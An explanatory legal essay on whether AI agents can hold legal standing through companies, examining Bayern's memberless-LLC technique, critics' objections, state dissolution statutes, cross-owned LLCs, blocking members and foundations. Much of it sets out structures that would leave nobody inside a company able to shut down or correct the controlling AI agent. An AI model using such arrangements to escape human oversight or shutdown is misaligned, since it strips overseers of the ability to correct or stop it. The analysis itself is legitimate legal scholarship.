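# Can AI agents gain legal standing through companies or collectives?

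## Legal persons, standing to sue and the parts of a company

An AI agent is software that pursues goals by taking actions, such as making contracts or payments, without step-by-step human instruction. The law does not treat an agent as owning money or owing debts. A company can do both, so some lawyers have looked to company law and considered having an agent run a company. The company would hold the rights and duties, and the agent would decide how to use them. Such a company is a corporate wrapper.

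Whether a wrapper gives the agent "legal standing" depends on what the phrase means. In the broad sense, something has standing if the law recognizes it as able to act and hold rights. Trial lawyers use the word more narrowly, to mean the right to bring a particular claim. Recognition as a state or government is a separate matter, which other governments decide.

### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings and companies are legal persons, and Roman law had already extended the status to towns and private associations. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, the law professor Bayern (2019) uses a deliberately minimal definition, under which a legal person is anything to which the law can attach at least one right, duty or power. A power here is the ability to change somebody's legal position. For example, a shopkeeper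 uses a power when accepting a customer's offer, because doing so creates a contract.

A company can be a legal person without having a mind. To form a limited liability company in Delaware, where many US businesses register, somebody files a certificate with the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of whoever will accept court papers for it. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the company normally exists as "a separate legal entity" from the moment of filing until its certificate is cancelled. It can own a warehouse or owe rent on one. The people involved in the company can think and feel, but all of them can leave without it becoming a different company.

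So a lack of feeling cannot by itself rule software out. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that a machine that signs a contract need not consciously understand the deal, provided the other side can rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it signed. The obstacle is that someone with the authority to make law has to treat software as a holder of rights, as legislatures have expressly done for companies.

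Kurki would not accept the thin definition. A legislature might worry that household robots feel pain and ban gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots matter for their own sake, the ban arguably gives them a right, but it would be strange to call them legal persons for that reason alone, since animals have similar protection and lawyers class animals as non-persons. Kurki seems right about how lawyers use the word. The disagreement matters less for a business, because an entity that owns property, makes contracts and answers for its debts in its own name is a legal person under either definition.

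### Capacity, standing and constitutional rights

Capacity is the personal right to sue and the corresponding exposure to being sued, and it is separate from the ability to hold rights. Statutes usually give it to companies. The *Powers* section of the Code of the District of Columbia, for instance, gives every limited liability company the capacity to sue and be sued in its own name. In US federal courts, under *Title IV. Parties (Rules 17-25)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a human being's capacity depends on the law of their home, and a corporation's depends on the law under which its founders organised it. For most other bodies, capacity depends on the law of the state where the court sits. This matters for unregistered DAOs, which are groups that vote and hold funds through programs on a blockchain.

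An institution can employ people and still lack the legal capacity to be sued. In the Eighth Circuit's *Lundquist v. University of South Dakota Sanford School of Medicine* (2013), a former employee accused a medical school of refusing to accommodate her disabilities. The state legislature had created the school by statute, but it had given the power to sue and be sued to the nine-member Board of Regents that controls the university. The judges therefore held that she could not sue the school in its own name. A separate suit against the Board had already failed because she had not served the papers properly. The appeal court did not decide whether the school had discriminated against her. A customer who sued "the AI agent" would be making the same kind of mistake, and an AI agent is even less of an institution than the medical school.

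Standing in the narrow sense depends on the claim as well as the claimant. In federal court, a claimant must show an injury of its own, traceable to the defendant, that a court order could remedy. A cloud storage company has standing to sue its own customers for unpaid bills but not to sue a competitor's customers for bills they owe the competitor, although its capacity to sue is the same in both cases.

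Bayern's argument does not cover constitutional rights. The former federal judge Forrest (2024), in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, points out that US law has never had a single definition of a person, and that those it counts as persons have held very unequal rights. If an AI system were called a legal person, a court would therefore still have to decide which rights it had. Forrest thinks some limits would be prudent, since a sentient AI with unlimited First Amendment rights, for example, might spread misinformation to manipulate people. An entity can also have moral claims without commercial abilities, or the reverse. An infant matters morally and has the law's protection but cannot run a business, while a company can sign contracts although nobody supposes that it can suffer.

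### The parts of an LLC

The limited liability company, or LLC, is a US business entity whose internal rules come mainly from a private contract. Its owners are called members. A member normally has a vote and a share of the profits, but the Delaware Code allows an agreement that gives members no votes, and it allows someone to become the only member without putting in money or taking a share of the profits.

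The manager runs the business and doesn't have to be a member. If the contract doesn't provide for a manager, the Delaware Code leaves management to the members in proportion to their shares of the profits, and members who hold more than half of those shares decide. Each member and each manager can bind the company to a deal unless the contract says otherwise.

That contract is the operating agreement (Delaware's own term is "limited liability company agreement"). It can be written, oral or implied, and a sole owner can make one alone. Nobody has to file it with the state. The Delaware Code's declared policy is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract", so founders can change most of the default rules. Much of the information about who controls an LLC is therefore in an agreement that outsiders cannot see.

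A company's registered agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is the person or firm in the state that accepts court papers and official mail for the company. Under the Delaware Code, it cannot do this solely through a virtual office. The company must also give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human who can receive messages. That human may be an employee or another designated contact, and need not own or control anything.

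Limited liability means that the company alone owes its debts. If a founder puts $10,000 into an LLC and it ends up owing $50,000, the founder can lose the $10,000, but creditors cannot normally take the founder's house to cover the rest. The protection covers debts that someone would owe "solely" for being a member or acting as a manager. It does not protect a founder who personally defrauds a customer or guarantees the company's loan.

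After dissolution, a company may only settle its affairs and end. A Delaware company can dissolve on a date or event set in its operating agreement, by a vote of members holding more than two-thirds of the profits, when it loses its last member, or by court order if it is no longer reasonably practicable to carry on the business as the agreement requires. Under the Delaware Code, those winding up the company can still sue, defend lawsuits and sell property in its name. They must pay or provide for creditors before distributing what remains to the members. This includes setting money aside for unknown claims that, based on facts the company knows, are likely to surface within ten years. Once they have finished, cancelling the company's certificate ends its separate existence.

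These rules vary from state to state, so courts need to know which state's company law applies. Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the place where a company was formed governs its internal governance, wherever it does business. The Delaware Code applies this rule to LLCs formed elsewhere, extends it to the liability of their members and managers, and bars the state from refusing to register them because their home law is different. The West Virginia Code's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* has the same rule, but registering there does not let an outside LLC carry on business or use powers that a local LLC could not.

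The rule covers only a company's internal matters, such as who may vote and what a manager owes the owners. It does not put a customer's contract or a tax bill under the law of the company's home state. But because of the rule, an unusual ownership structure may need approval from only one state, and Bayern relies on this.

### Four relations between an AI agent and a company

Suppose an AI agent buys disk space wholesale and resells it to small firms as cloud storage. It sets prices, signs up customers and pays suppliers. Its founder, Ruth, has registered a Delaware company, Larder LLC, for the business. How much difference the company makes depends on the agent's relationship to it, and a good test is to ask who owns the money, whom an unhappy customer sues, and who can switch the agent off. One person may have the legal authority to order a shutdown while another has the server password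 needed to carry it out.

At first the agent is a tool. Ruth and two employees decide what Larder sells, and the agent carries out the sales. Kurki likens a computer in this position to a pen. When someone buys shares through a website, the buyer, not the machine, has made the contract. Customers' payments belong to Larder. If the agent loses a customer's files, the customer sues Larder and can't claim Ruth's savings unless she has done something wrong herself or promised to cover the debt. Ruth can switch the agent off at any time, or tell an employee to do it, and go back to taking orders by email.

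If Ruth lets the employees go and writes an operating agreement under which Larder follows the agent's decisions on prices, suppliers and payments, the agent manages the company in substance. It is probably still not a manager under Delaware law, because the Delaware Code defines a manager as "a person" whom the agreement names or designates, and its long list of persons includes trusts, committees and governments but does not mention software. An advocate could argue that the agent falls under the list's final words, "any other individual or entity", but everything before those words is a human being or a legal or social arrangement among human beings.

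Little has changed for outsiders. The money still belongs to Larder, Ruth has a claim to the profits when Larder distributes them, and the customer with the lost files still sues Larder. Ruth can dismiss the agent by changing the agreement, or she can dissolve the company. Her control is weaker if she has accepted terms that make changes difficult, such as a clause requiring an outsider's consent.

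Ownership is harder to arrange. Ruth would have to transfer her membership to the agent, which would then have the owner's votes and a right to the profits. But a member, too, must be a "person", and profits can only be paid to someone who can own money. If the agent is only a piece of property, it can't receive the membership. Larder would still own the takings and would still be the defendant. Even if the transfer worked and Ruth lost her say in Larder, she might still own the software and rent the server, and could then shut the agent down as her own property. A founder could try to avoid the difficulty by making a second company the member and letting the agent run that company. But the second company raises the same question of ownership. Either a human owns it, and the agent is again a manager under a human owner, or no human does.

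The most debated arrangement is a company with no human owner and the agent in sole control. Bayern contends that existing LLC statutes allow this if a founder hands control to software in the operating agreement and then leaves. Ruth would first transfer the software and any hardware to Larder, so the agent would run the company that owns it. All the takings would belong to Larder, which would have no members to receive profits. The customer would sue Larder and deliver the papers to its registered agent. Somebody would then have to respond, since a defendant who ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. Bayern suggests either software that can hire a lawyer or a lawyer on retainer from the start whose only power is to defend the company.

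Nobody inside Larder could switch this agent off, but outsiders could still stop it indirectly. A hosting firm could close its account, and a customer who won in court could try to collect from its bank account. The registered agent could resign if Larder failed to supply a current human contact, and Delaware would cancel the company's certificate if Larder found no replacement within 30 days of the resignation being filed. Bayern accepts that regulators would keep their powers and that the state might seek to dissolve the company. A Delaware court can also dissolve an LLC whose business has become unworkable, but this ordinary route would be hard to use against Larder. The request must come from, or on behalf of, a member or manager, and Larder would have no member and perhaps, in law, no manager.

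Even then the agent would not be a legal person. Larder would hold every right and owe every debt, and the agent would have what Bayern calls "a very close surrogate for legal personhood". In Delaware the surrogate might not last long, because an LLC there dissolves when it loses its last member unless a new one joins within 90 days or another period set by the operating agreement.

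## The argument that a company can exist with no members

Bayern (2014) first proposed a company with no owners as a legal structure for software that handles its own money. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* describes a program that stores backup copies of customers' files, takes payment in bitcoin and spends its income on more disk space. Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without banks, so the program would not need a bank account in anybody's name. But it still could not own a building or sue a customer who refused to pay. A memberless company, an LLC that continues to exist after its last member has left, could do both.

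The technique, as Bayern set it out again in 2019 in answer to critics, has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any hardware the software depends on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves, and nobody takes the founder's place.

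The technique uses an LLC because corporations are less flexible. US law requires a corporation's managers to be human, as *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* points out, but another company can manage an LLC.

For the technique to work, five things have to be true:

1. One person can form an LLC.
2. Its operating agreement can defer to software.
3. The company can outlive its last member.
4. Nobody is then left with the power to change it from inside.
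5. Other states have to accept the result.

Most of the published dispute is about whether the company can outlive its last member.

### An agreement that defers to software

One person can now form an LLC without controversy, but the one-owner company was once a loophole too. Bayern quotes a 1938 law review article by Warner Fuller, who found hardly any statutes that expressly authorized one-person corporations. Courts mostly accepted such companies anyway, and Bayern sees the memberless company as a further extension of the same kind. The comparison is limited because a one-person company still has an owner who can sell it, redirect it or close it.

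Deferring to software is easier to challenge. Courts don't enforce a contract if its terms are too vague to show what the parties agreed. Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has argued that contracts which defer to algorithms may fail for this reason. She was not writing about LLCs, but the point could apply to Larder, Ruth's cloud storage company. If Larder's operating agreement commits it to buying whatever disk space the agent chooses, at whatever price the agent accepts, nobody can tell from the agreement what Larder will do.

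Bayern answers that courts already enforce much less definite agreements than this, and that a founder can make the terms as definite as necessary. A court does need a way to check what the software decided. Ruth could, for instance, name a particular program in the agreement and provide that only orders carrying its digital signature count as Larder's decisions. A judge could then read those orders in a log afterwards, even without being able to predict them. Bayern, Burri, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call the general idea the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". Under this principle, a company's founding agreement can adopt the actions of any physical system as the company's own acts. Companies already do this in a small way when payroll software applies a scheduled pay rise without a manager looking at it.

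A standard summary of US agency law, which Bayern quoted in 2014, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Larder would be the user, so an order placed by the agent would be Larder's order. Ruth would not have to show that the agent is Larder's representative in the legal sense, as an employee might be.

Bayern seems right about vagueness, but New York has a more concrete problem with whom the agreement binds. In *Wythe Berry LLC v. Goldman* (2024), a New York appeal court held that an operating agreement bound the members who had signed it but not the company, which had not signed. The law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2025) reports that the same court soon applied the rule again. If Ruth alone signed Larder's agreement and then left, a New York court might find that it no longer bound anyone in the company. She could guard against this by signing a second time, expressly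 on Larder's behalf. Stradley Ronon's *Drawing the Line* explains that the judges contrasted New York with states that follow the uniform act on LLCs. In those states, and in Delaware, the operating agreement binds the company whether or not it has signed.

### Statutes on companies that lose their last member

The uniform act is a model that states can adopt with changes. Bayern, writing on a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2019), counts more than twenty states that base their LLC laws on it. Under the current text of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006, last amended 2013), an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". People with a right to the company's payouts can prevent this by admitting a new member within that time.

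Bayern reads the 90-day rule as a default, meaning it applies only if the operating agreement doesn't replace it. There is good evidence for this reading. The act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change includes the grounds on which a court may dissolve a company, but not the 90-day rule. The drafters' official comment also classes the rule as a default. So it seems Ruth could write an agreement under which Larder never dissolves for lack of members.

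The drafters probably expected a company to be without members only for short periods. In an example from Bayern's 2014 essay, a family LLC passes to the surviving parent, that parent dies, and the agreement gives the children thirty days to decide whether to take over. The company has no members during those thirty days, and nobody in the family wants it to collapse. But the drafters set no limit on how long an agreement can let a company go without members, and Bayern's argument is stronger on the wording alone.

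Several states have enacted the 90-day rule with small variations. The Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution*, which the legislature renumbered from 1 October 2026, and the Florida Statutes' *Events causing dissolution* (2023) follow the model act closely. Under the Minnesota Statutes' *Events Causing Dissolution* (2026), the 90 days start only once the company has had a first member. California also has the 90-day limit, but in the text published by the law firm KEYTLaw, when a sole member dies, the interest may pass to the heirs, who then become members without anyone's consent. These 90-day clauses contain no exception for operating agreements. Whether a founder can remove the limit therefore depends on each state's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and judges there may decide how much weight to give the model act's comments.

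New York's rule is much less favourable to Bayern's argument. Under section 701 of its LLC law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Dissolution*, a company dissolves "at any time there are no members" unless the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue the company and to the admission of a new member. The representative must agree within 180 days or another period set in the operating agreement.

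Bayern cites the 180-day period as explicit permission for a company to exist without members, but it looks more like a deadline for finding a replacement. The new member's status is backdated to the moment the old member's ended, so if somebody joins in time, the law treats the company as having had a member all along. If nobody joins, nothing in the section preserves the company. Even if Ruth set the period at a thousand years, a judge would still see a company with no member and no replacement.

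The New York exception begins with the words "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement", and Bayern could argue that these words allow Ruth's agreement to let the company continue without members. But they qualify the exception rather than the rule that a company without members dissolves, so the more natural reading is that they let an agreement rule the exception out.

Delaware's section 18-801 works the same way but allows 90 days instead of 180. The last member's representative can agree to continue the company and either become a member or nominate someone else, or the operating agreement can provide for a successor. In each case, the company survives because it gets a new member. Registering Larder elsewhere would therefore have suited Ruth better if she wanted it to continue with no members.

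Bayern's clearest example is Virginia, whose statute expressly allows an LLC to have no members when it is formed. As Bayern read it in 2019, the statute also sets no default time limit for replacing a last member who has left. North Carolina dropped its requirement that a new LLC have at least one initial member. Provisions like these allow for shelf companies, which someone registers in advance and keeps until a buyer needs one. Bayern accepts that having no members until a buyer is found is different from operating without any.

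The uniform act supports this point less than Bayern claims. Bayern writes that it explicitly allows people to create LLCs without members. The 2006 version let an organizer file the certificate before the company had a member, but its drafters explained that the company did not exist until it had one and the organizer had made a second filing. The 2013 amendments removed that option, and a company now forms only when at least one person becomes a member. The drafters therefore did not want a company to start without members, though they expected that some companies would later lose all of theirs.

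### Scherer's objections

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has been Bayern's most persistent critic, first in a series of blog posts and then in a law journal. His argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC once it has no members.

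Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the specific rules on dissolution should prevail over it. This must be right, because if the definition ended a company when its last member died, there would be no company left for the legal representative to save during the 180 days. The Uniform Law Commission has also told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions. But this is not enough to establish Bayern's argument in New York, because the dissolution section itself calls for a new member.

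Scherer also argues that an LLC under the uniform act must be run by either its members or managers, so courts would not recognize one that has neither. But the act defines a "member-managed" company as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC falls under one label or the other, even if nobody is in charge. Under the official comments, a company remains manager-managed while the manager's post is vacant, which supports Bayern's position.

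The act's definition of an operating agreement is more of a problem for Bayern. It is an agreement "of all the members", including a sole member. Once Larder has no members, a critic could argue that it has no operating agreement either, and so nothing that gives the agent's decisions legal effect. The best reply is probably that Ruth made the agreement while she was a member, and that a company does not lose its internal rules when its only owner dies. No drafter would have wanted the family company in Bayern's example to lose its rules that way.

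Scherer also appeals to the purpose of the law. New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he takes as a sign that the legislature wanted human beings in ultimate control. Bayern points out that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, so the pronouns are not strong evidence of that intent. Scherer also quotes a legal dictionary that describes law as ordering "human activities and relations". Bayern answers that a company without human members can still serve people. For example, donors who want to reward anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can check might prefer a company that pays out automatically and that none of them can interfere with. The beneficiaries would change constantly, and there would be little reason to make them members.

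Bayern thinks a simpler argument lies behind these, that courts would find the result absurd. Bayern replies that judges will meet the question in a particular case, probably long after the founder has gone. For example, a robot's LLC might buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that no human owns the company. If they sue, it is hard to see what legal wrong they have suffered or what a judge should do about the house. Returning it to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unfair to the company's creditors and give the seller a windfall.

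This is a good argument against undoing past deals, but a court could dissolve the company without undoing any of them. The company would still have to honour its contracts. It would sell the house, pay its creditors and close. An unpaid supplier or the founder's heirs could bring the challenge, and unlike the neighbours, they would have money at stake. The heirs might want the house, which is worth $390,000.

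Bayern is more convincing on what would lead a judge to intervene. Courts generally look for some harm before they refuse to apply a statute as written, and Bayern says Scherer names no specific harm. People have used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive apartments, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason. If a memberless company defrauds its customers, the law can deal with the fraud. Unlike Scherer, LoPucki accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* that the technique works but objects to its consequences.

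### What the founder leaves behind

The founder has to leave because a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits. But under the uniform act, a founder who leaves still has some influence. They keep the right to any payouts and become a "transferee", someone with a financial claim but no vote.

As Larder's only transferee, Ruth could consent to the admission of a new member before the 90 days ran out, and that member could then change any of Larder's arrangements. If Larder dissolved instead, she might be able to appoint the person who winds it up, or ask a court to do so. To cut her connection to Larder completely, she would also have to give up her right to payouts, perhaps by selling it to Larder before she leaves, but Bayern's four steps do not include this.

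By default, amending the operating agreement requires the consent of all the members, and Larder would have none once Ruth had left completely. If the agreement names a particular version of the agent and that version turns out to have a serious bug, nobody could validly replace it. The act lets an operating agreement set its own procedure for amendments, so Ruth could give an outside engineer a limited power to approve repairs. But making that power more useful would also weaken the claim that nobody can change Larder from inside.

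The uniform act's filing rules are also a problem. Since 2013 the act has required an annual report that names at least one member, or one manager if the company is manager-managed, and an operating agreement cannot waive this. Larder would have no member to name, and the agent is unlikely to count as a manager because the act's definition of a person, like Delaware's, does not mention software. Bayern's fallback is for two LLCs to own each other, so that each has a member on paper.

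### From the founder's exit to day 90 and beyond

Suppose Ruth leaves Larder on 1 March. Its operating agreement puts the agent in charge but has no provision for the company running out of members. The effect of her departure depends on whether she formed Larder in a state that uses the uniform act's wording or in New York.

Under the uniform act, Larder is still an active company on 2 March. The agent can go on signing up customers and paying suppliers, and the contracts are as valid as they were in February. In New York, Larder has already dissolved, unless somebody acts to keep it going by 28 August, 180 days after Ruth left. It isn't obvious who could do that, because the section calls for the last member's "legal representative". That makes sense if she has died or gone bankrupt, but Ruth is alive and solvent and has only resigned.

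The 90 days end on 30 May. If nobody has joined by then, the company under the uniform act dissolves too, and it may then only settle its affairs. If the agent signs a new five-year storage contract in June, it is probably exceeding what a dissolved company may do. Outsiders may not notice the dissolution, because filing a notice of it with the state is optional and the company's website can stay up.

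Larder could still last for some time. The act allows a dissolved company to keep its business running for a reasonable period, and courts have set no fixed limit. The official comments cite a 1972 Ohio case about a partnership whose main asset was a lease. The judges accepted that the partners could keep operating under the lease until it expired, as part of winding up, if that was the only way to get its value. Bayern concludes that even a dissolved company could be a vehicle for software for years, because people who are not members can carry out the winding up.

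That is true, but the agent's role would not be secure. The operating agreement cannot cancel the duty to wind up the company. If the company has no members, the act assigns the winding up to the last member's legal representative, then to a person the transferees choose, and a court can appoint someone if a transferee applies. The agent also could not reverse the dissolution, because that requires the consent of each member.

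In New York, the rescue period ends on 28 August. If a representative had admitted a new member on 27 August, the law would have treated that person as a member since 1 March, and the company would have continued without interruption.

Suppose Ruth had added a clause saying that Larder does not dissolve for lack of members. If Bayern is right about the uniform act, Larder would continue past 30 May until it ran out of money or the state dissolved it for some other reason. The same clause would probably have no effect in New York.

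### Acceptance in other states

Bayern needs only one state to allow the arrangement. Under the internal affairs rule, other states would then apply the law of Larder's home state to questions about its membership. The Delaware Supreme Court called this rule "well established" in 2005. According to the uniform act's comments, most courts also refuse to dissolve a company formed in another state. So if Minnesota, for example, accepted Larder, an Ohio judge who disapproved would usually have no power to dissolve it.

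There are exceptions. In 1965, a California appeal court held that the state's courts should oversee the winding up of a Delaware corporation. It treated the matter as one of convenience and fairness to those involved, not as a limit on its power. A judge dealing with a local business that has local creditors and no human owner might reason the same way.

New York could also refuse to treat an out-of-state company with no members as an LLC. It defines an out-of-state LLC as an organization in which some or all of the people entitled to payouts or votes have limited liability, and a company in which nobody is entitled to either arguably falls outside that definition. Bayern would presumably answer that a definition should not have such a large effect. Delaware, by contrast, accepts a company as a foreign LLC if its home law calls it an LLC.

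### What courts have decided

When an LLC's only member has gone bankrupt, courts have looked for somebody to take over the company. In *In re Albright* (2003), a Colorado bankruptcy court held that the trustee, who collects a bankrupt person's assets for creditors, had gained control of the debtor's single-member LLC and could have it sell its land. In *In re Modanlo* (2006), a Maryland bankruptcy court applied Delaware law to a similar case and allowed the trustee of a bankrupt sole member to revive the LLC and run it. Both trustees wanted control so they could reach the company's assets for the creditors, not so the company could exist without an owner.

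Death produces similar disputes, although the recent Delaware cases involve companies with surviving members. One concerned Stone Ash, LLC, which held a large block of shares in a cannabis business. According to the court's opinion, when one of its two members died, his membership ended and his economic rights passed to his estate. The other man, who had owned only 10 percent, became the sole member and sole manager. If he had also died, Stone Ash would have been in the same position as Bayern's family company.

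In *Gurney-Goldman v. Goldman* (2024), heirs to a New York property fortune made up of hundreds of entities disputed who could use a dead member's rights. According to the winning side's appeal brief, the Court of Chancery held that the member's personal representative could exercise all of his rights in order to settle the estate. The losing side appealed. If the ruling applies to a company with a single member, it would give the representative a strong position during the 90 days in which Delaware allows the company to be rescued.

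These cases are weak evidence about a founder who leaves on purpose. The trustees and heirs in them had a financial reason to step in, and the statutes gave them a way to do it. If Ruth has sold Larder her right to payouts, she has no such reason, and neither do her heirs, who inherit nothing in Larder. A judge could still follow the bankruptcy cases and look for a human to put in charge, but it is unclear who that would be.

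No court appears to have ruled on a permanently memberless LLC run by software. In June 2025, Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* still presented as a hypothesis to test the idea that an AI might manage a Wyoming LLC or hold a share in one. Someone may have tried to create a memberless LLC without drawing attention, since operating agreements are private and nobody may have a reason to investigate a small company that keeps paying its bills after its founder leaves.

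## Powerless members, ownerless foundations and AI managers

Bayern suggests two ways a founder might put software in charge without using a memberless LLC. Two companies can own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either. Alternatively, a company can keep its human members under an agreement that almost never lets them act.

### Two companies that own each other

Suppose Ruth forms a second company, Pantry LLC, alongside her cloud storage business, Larder. She starts as the only member of both, and gives each an operating agreement under which the company does what the agent decides. She then has each company admit the other as a member, and resigns from both. Each company is now the other's only member.

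This avoids several of the problems with a memberless company. The 90-day limit never starts, Larder has a member to name in its annual report, and Pantry can consent to changes to Larder's operating agreement.

Pantry does whatever the agent decides, so unless the agreements forbid it, the agent could use Pantry's consent to rewrite the terms on which it runs Larder. If Ruth forbids all changes, Larder is again stuck with any faulty version of the agent.

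Ruth would have more trouble with corporations. If Larder and Pantry were Delaware corporations and Larder held most of the voting shares in Pantry, Pantry could not vote the shares it owned in Larder. This rule prevents Larder's directors from using Pantry's votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and Bayern adds that neither LLC would need to vote, because the operating agreements already put the agent in charge. According to *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Swiss law rules out circular ownership of a corporation because nobody could vote at the annual shareholders' meeting. American LLCs don't ordinarily have to hold an annual meeting.

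Bayern thinks cross-ownership should be relatively uncontroversial. It answers the objections that rest on the wording of the statutes, since a company counts as a "person" and can be a member, but not Scherer's claim that legislatures wanted humans in ultimate control. A judge who accepted that claim could treat Larder and Pantry as a single business with no owner. Each company also depends on the other's survival. If Pantry lost its registered agent and Delaware cancelled its certificate, Larder would be left without a member.

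### Members who can hardly ever act

Bayern's other technique uses "vetogates", a term political scientists coined for points where opponents can block a bill. An operating agreement can contain any number of them.

In Bayern's most extreme example, an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and living far apart. Each receives a small payment for joining and runs almost no financial risk, because the company alone owes its debts. Any new business decision or change to the operating agreement needs 990 votes. Twenty members accept another small payment and promise to vote no on everything, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour, so nothing can pass while they keep their promise. Meanwhile, the software runs the business under the original agreement.

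Nobody would normally need to go this far. Four people who like the project could stay on as members, require unanimity for any interference with the agent, and sign private contracts not to interfere. This is much stronger than leaving Ruth as the sole member, free to change her mind, because one member who stays loyal to the project can block the other three.

Company law used to make such arrangements difficult. In the early and mid-1900s, courts looked closely at private voting agreements, and shareholders had to meet every year. Modern statutes expressly allow them even in corporations, and many small businesses require more than a simple majority for changes. Bayern therefore seems right that a court would find it hard to object to the technique itself.

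### Dissolution for deadlock

Under many LLC statutes, a blocked member can still, without anyone else's vote, ask a court to dissolve a company whose business has become unworkable. Members who can't agree on how to run a company sometimes end it this way.

Bayern calls court-ordered dissolution "extremely rare" and cites a 2009 Delaware decision in which the judge wrote that the court grants it "sparingly". Courts worry about destroying productive businesses and about taking sides between owners who are equally to blame. In 2010, a New York appeal court held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot operate effectively under its agreement to achieve its purpose.

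By that standard, Larder's members could disagree about everything without giving a judge grounds to dissolve the company, because the agent would still be selling storage, as the agreement provides. Delaware's Court of Chancery did dissolve a deadlocked company in *Fisk Ventures v. Segal* in 2009, but that company's operating agreement offered no way around the deadlock, and it had practically no business left to run. If the agent broke down and the members could not gather enough votes to replace it, Larder would be in a similar position, so blocked voting would protect the agent less.

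Bayern suggests having the members promise in private contracts not to seek dissolution. A judge might refuse to enforce such a promise, because under the uniform act even an operating agreement cannot change the grounds on which a court may dissolve a company.

The members may also have a financial reason to go to court. If Larder had 1,000 members with equal shares and $5 million left after paying its creditors, each member would get $5,000, probably far more than the payment for joining. Ruth could admit members who have no share in the profits, as Delaware permits, but then it would be unclear who should receive the $5 million.

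Bayern also argues that courts could not stop these arrangements in practice, because operating agreements are private and a promoter could invent a member for a company that has none. That may be true, but it shows only that the law would be hard to enforce, which doesn't help a founder who wants the company to survive a lawsuit.

### Foundations and other entities without owners

A foundation has no owners, so nobody has to leave it or give up a vote. In Swiss law, it is property that a founder dedicates to a specific purpose. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* describes a hypothetical founder like Brewster Kahle, who established the Internet Archive in 1996, except that this founder distrusts human managers and wants software to preserve the data forever. A Swiss foundation could probably own and operate that software.

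The foundation would still need people to oversee it. Only humans can be trustees of a Swiss foundation, the government requires at least three of them, and a public authority supervises most foundations permanently. The foundation must also benefit somebody. Swiss law tolerates eccentric purposes, but a foundation that ran an AI agent purely for the agent's own sake might be invalid because it had no beneficiaries. A foundation that runs a business has a better chance of being valid. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has accepted that when a foundation exists to preserve the business it runs, everyone with a stake in that business is a beneficiary. If Larder belonged to such a foundation, its customers and suppliers might therefore meet the requirement.

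The Swiss part of that analysis builds on co-author Häusermann's earlier reply to Bayern, *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*. Häusermann concludes that Swiss law does not permit memberless companies but should permit a non-profit foundation whose purpose matches what the software does. Häusermann also suspects that people will want software-run businesses with human owners more than ownerless ones. This seems likely, since someone who pays to build a profitable system will usually want the profits and some say in how it runs.

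The Cayman Islands allow a looser arrangement. Under a 2017 act, a foundation company can continue without members if its constitution allows it and the company has at least one supervisor. A supervisor can attend and vote at general meetings without being a member, and so can help hold the directors to account. The directors manage the company, and its secretary must have a licence or permission to provide company management services in the islands.

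The act does not require the directors or supervisors to be human. A company could fill either post and follow an agent's decisions. The secretary would be harder to replace with software, because a financial regulator oversees the firms that do this work. A secretary who disliked the arrangement could resign, and the foundation company would then have to find another or break the law.

### Who may be a director or manager

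Ruth might prefer to put the agent openly in charge. She could not make it a director of a Delaware corporation, because the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires each director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being.

It is unclear whether every corporation needs a board. The section lets a corporation's founding certificate provide for other arrangements, and Delaware allows the shareholders of a close corporation, a form meant for small groups of owners, to manage it themselves. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* describes a disagreement about how far this goes. LoPucki argues that corporate law does not require a board, and therefore does not require human managers. The law professors Bainbridge and Henderson think the law does not currently allow a company to do a board's job, and want to change the law so specialist firms can sell that service. Delaware's courts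 have not directly addressed the question.

Even if LoPucki is right, the exception does not let Ruth appoint the agent, because the section gives any powers taken from the board to the "person or persons" whom the certificate designates. Another company might qualify, but a program would not. Software could therefore use the exception only if it already controlled a company that could take the board's place.

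Before 2006, the United Kingdom put no restrictions on appointing one company as a director of another, according to Bainbridge, writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law. Every company now needs at least one human director, but any legal person can serve alongside that human, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006). The Archbishop of Canterbury counts as human for this purpose, although the office is itself a legal person.

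In 2015, Parliament passed a near-total ban on corporate directors. It had not taken effect when the law firm Burness Paull published its undated guide *Appointing and resigning company directors*. Without the ban, a British company could have Ruth and two software-controlled LLCs as its three directors. The company would satisfy the rule, and the LLCs could outvote her at every meeting. She could still resign, which would put the company in breach of the act until it found another human director.

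LLC statutes are more flexible because any "person" can be a manager. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* gives the example of Google and Facebook forming an LLC together and managing it. But software is unlikely to count as a person under these statutes, because no general law treats it as able to hold rights and duties.

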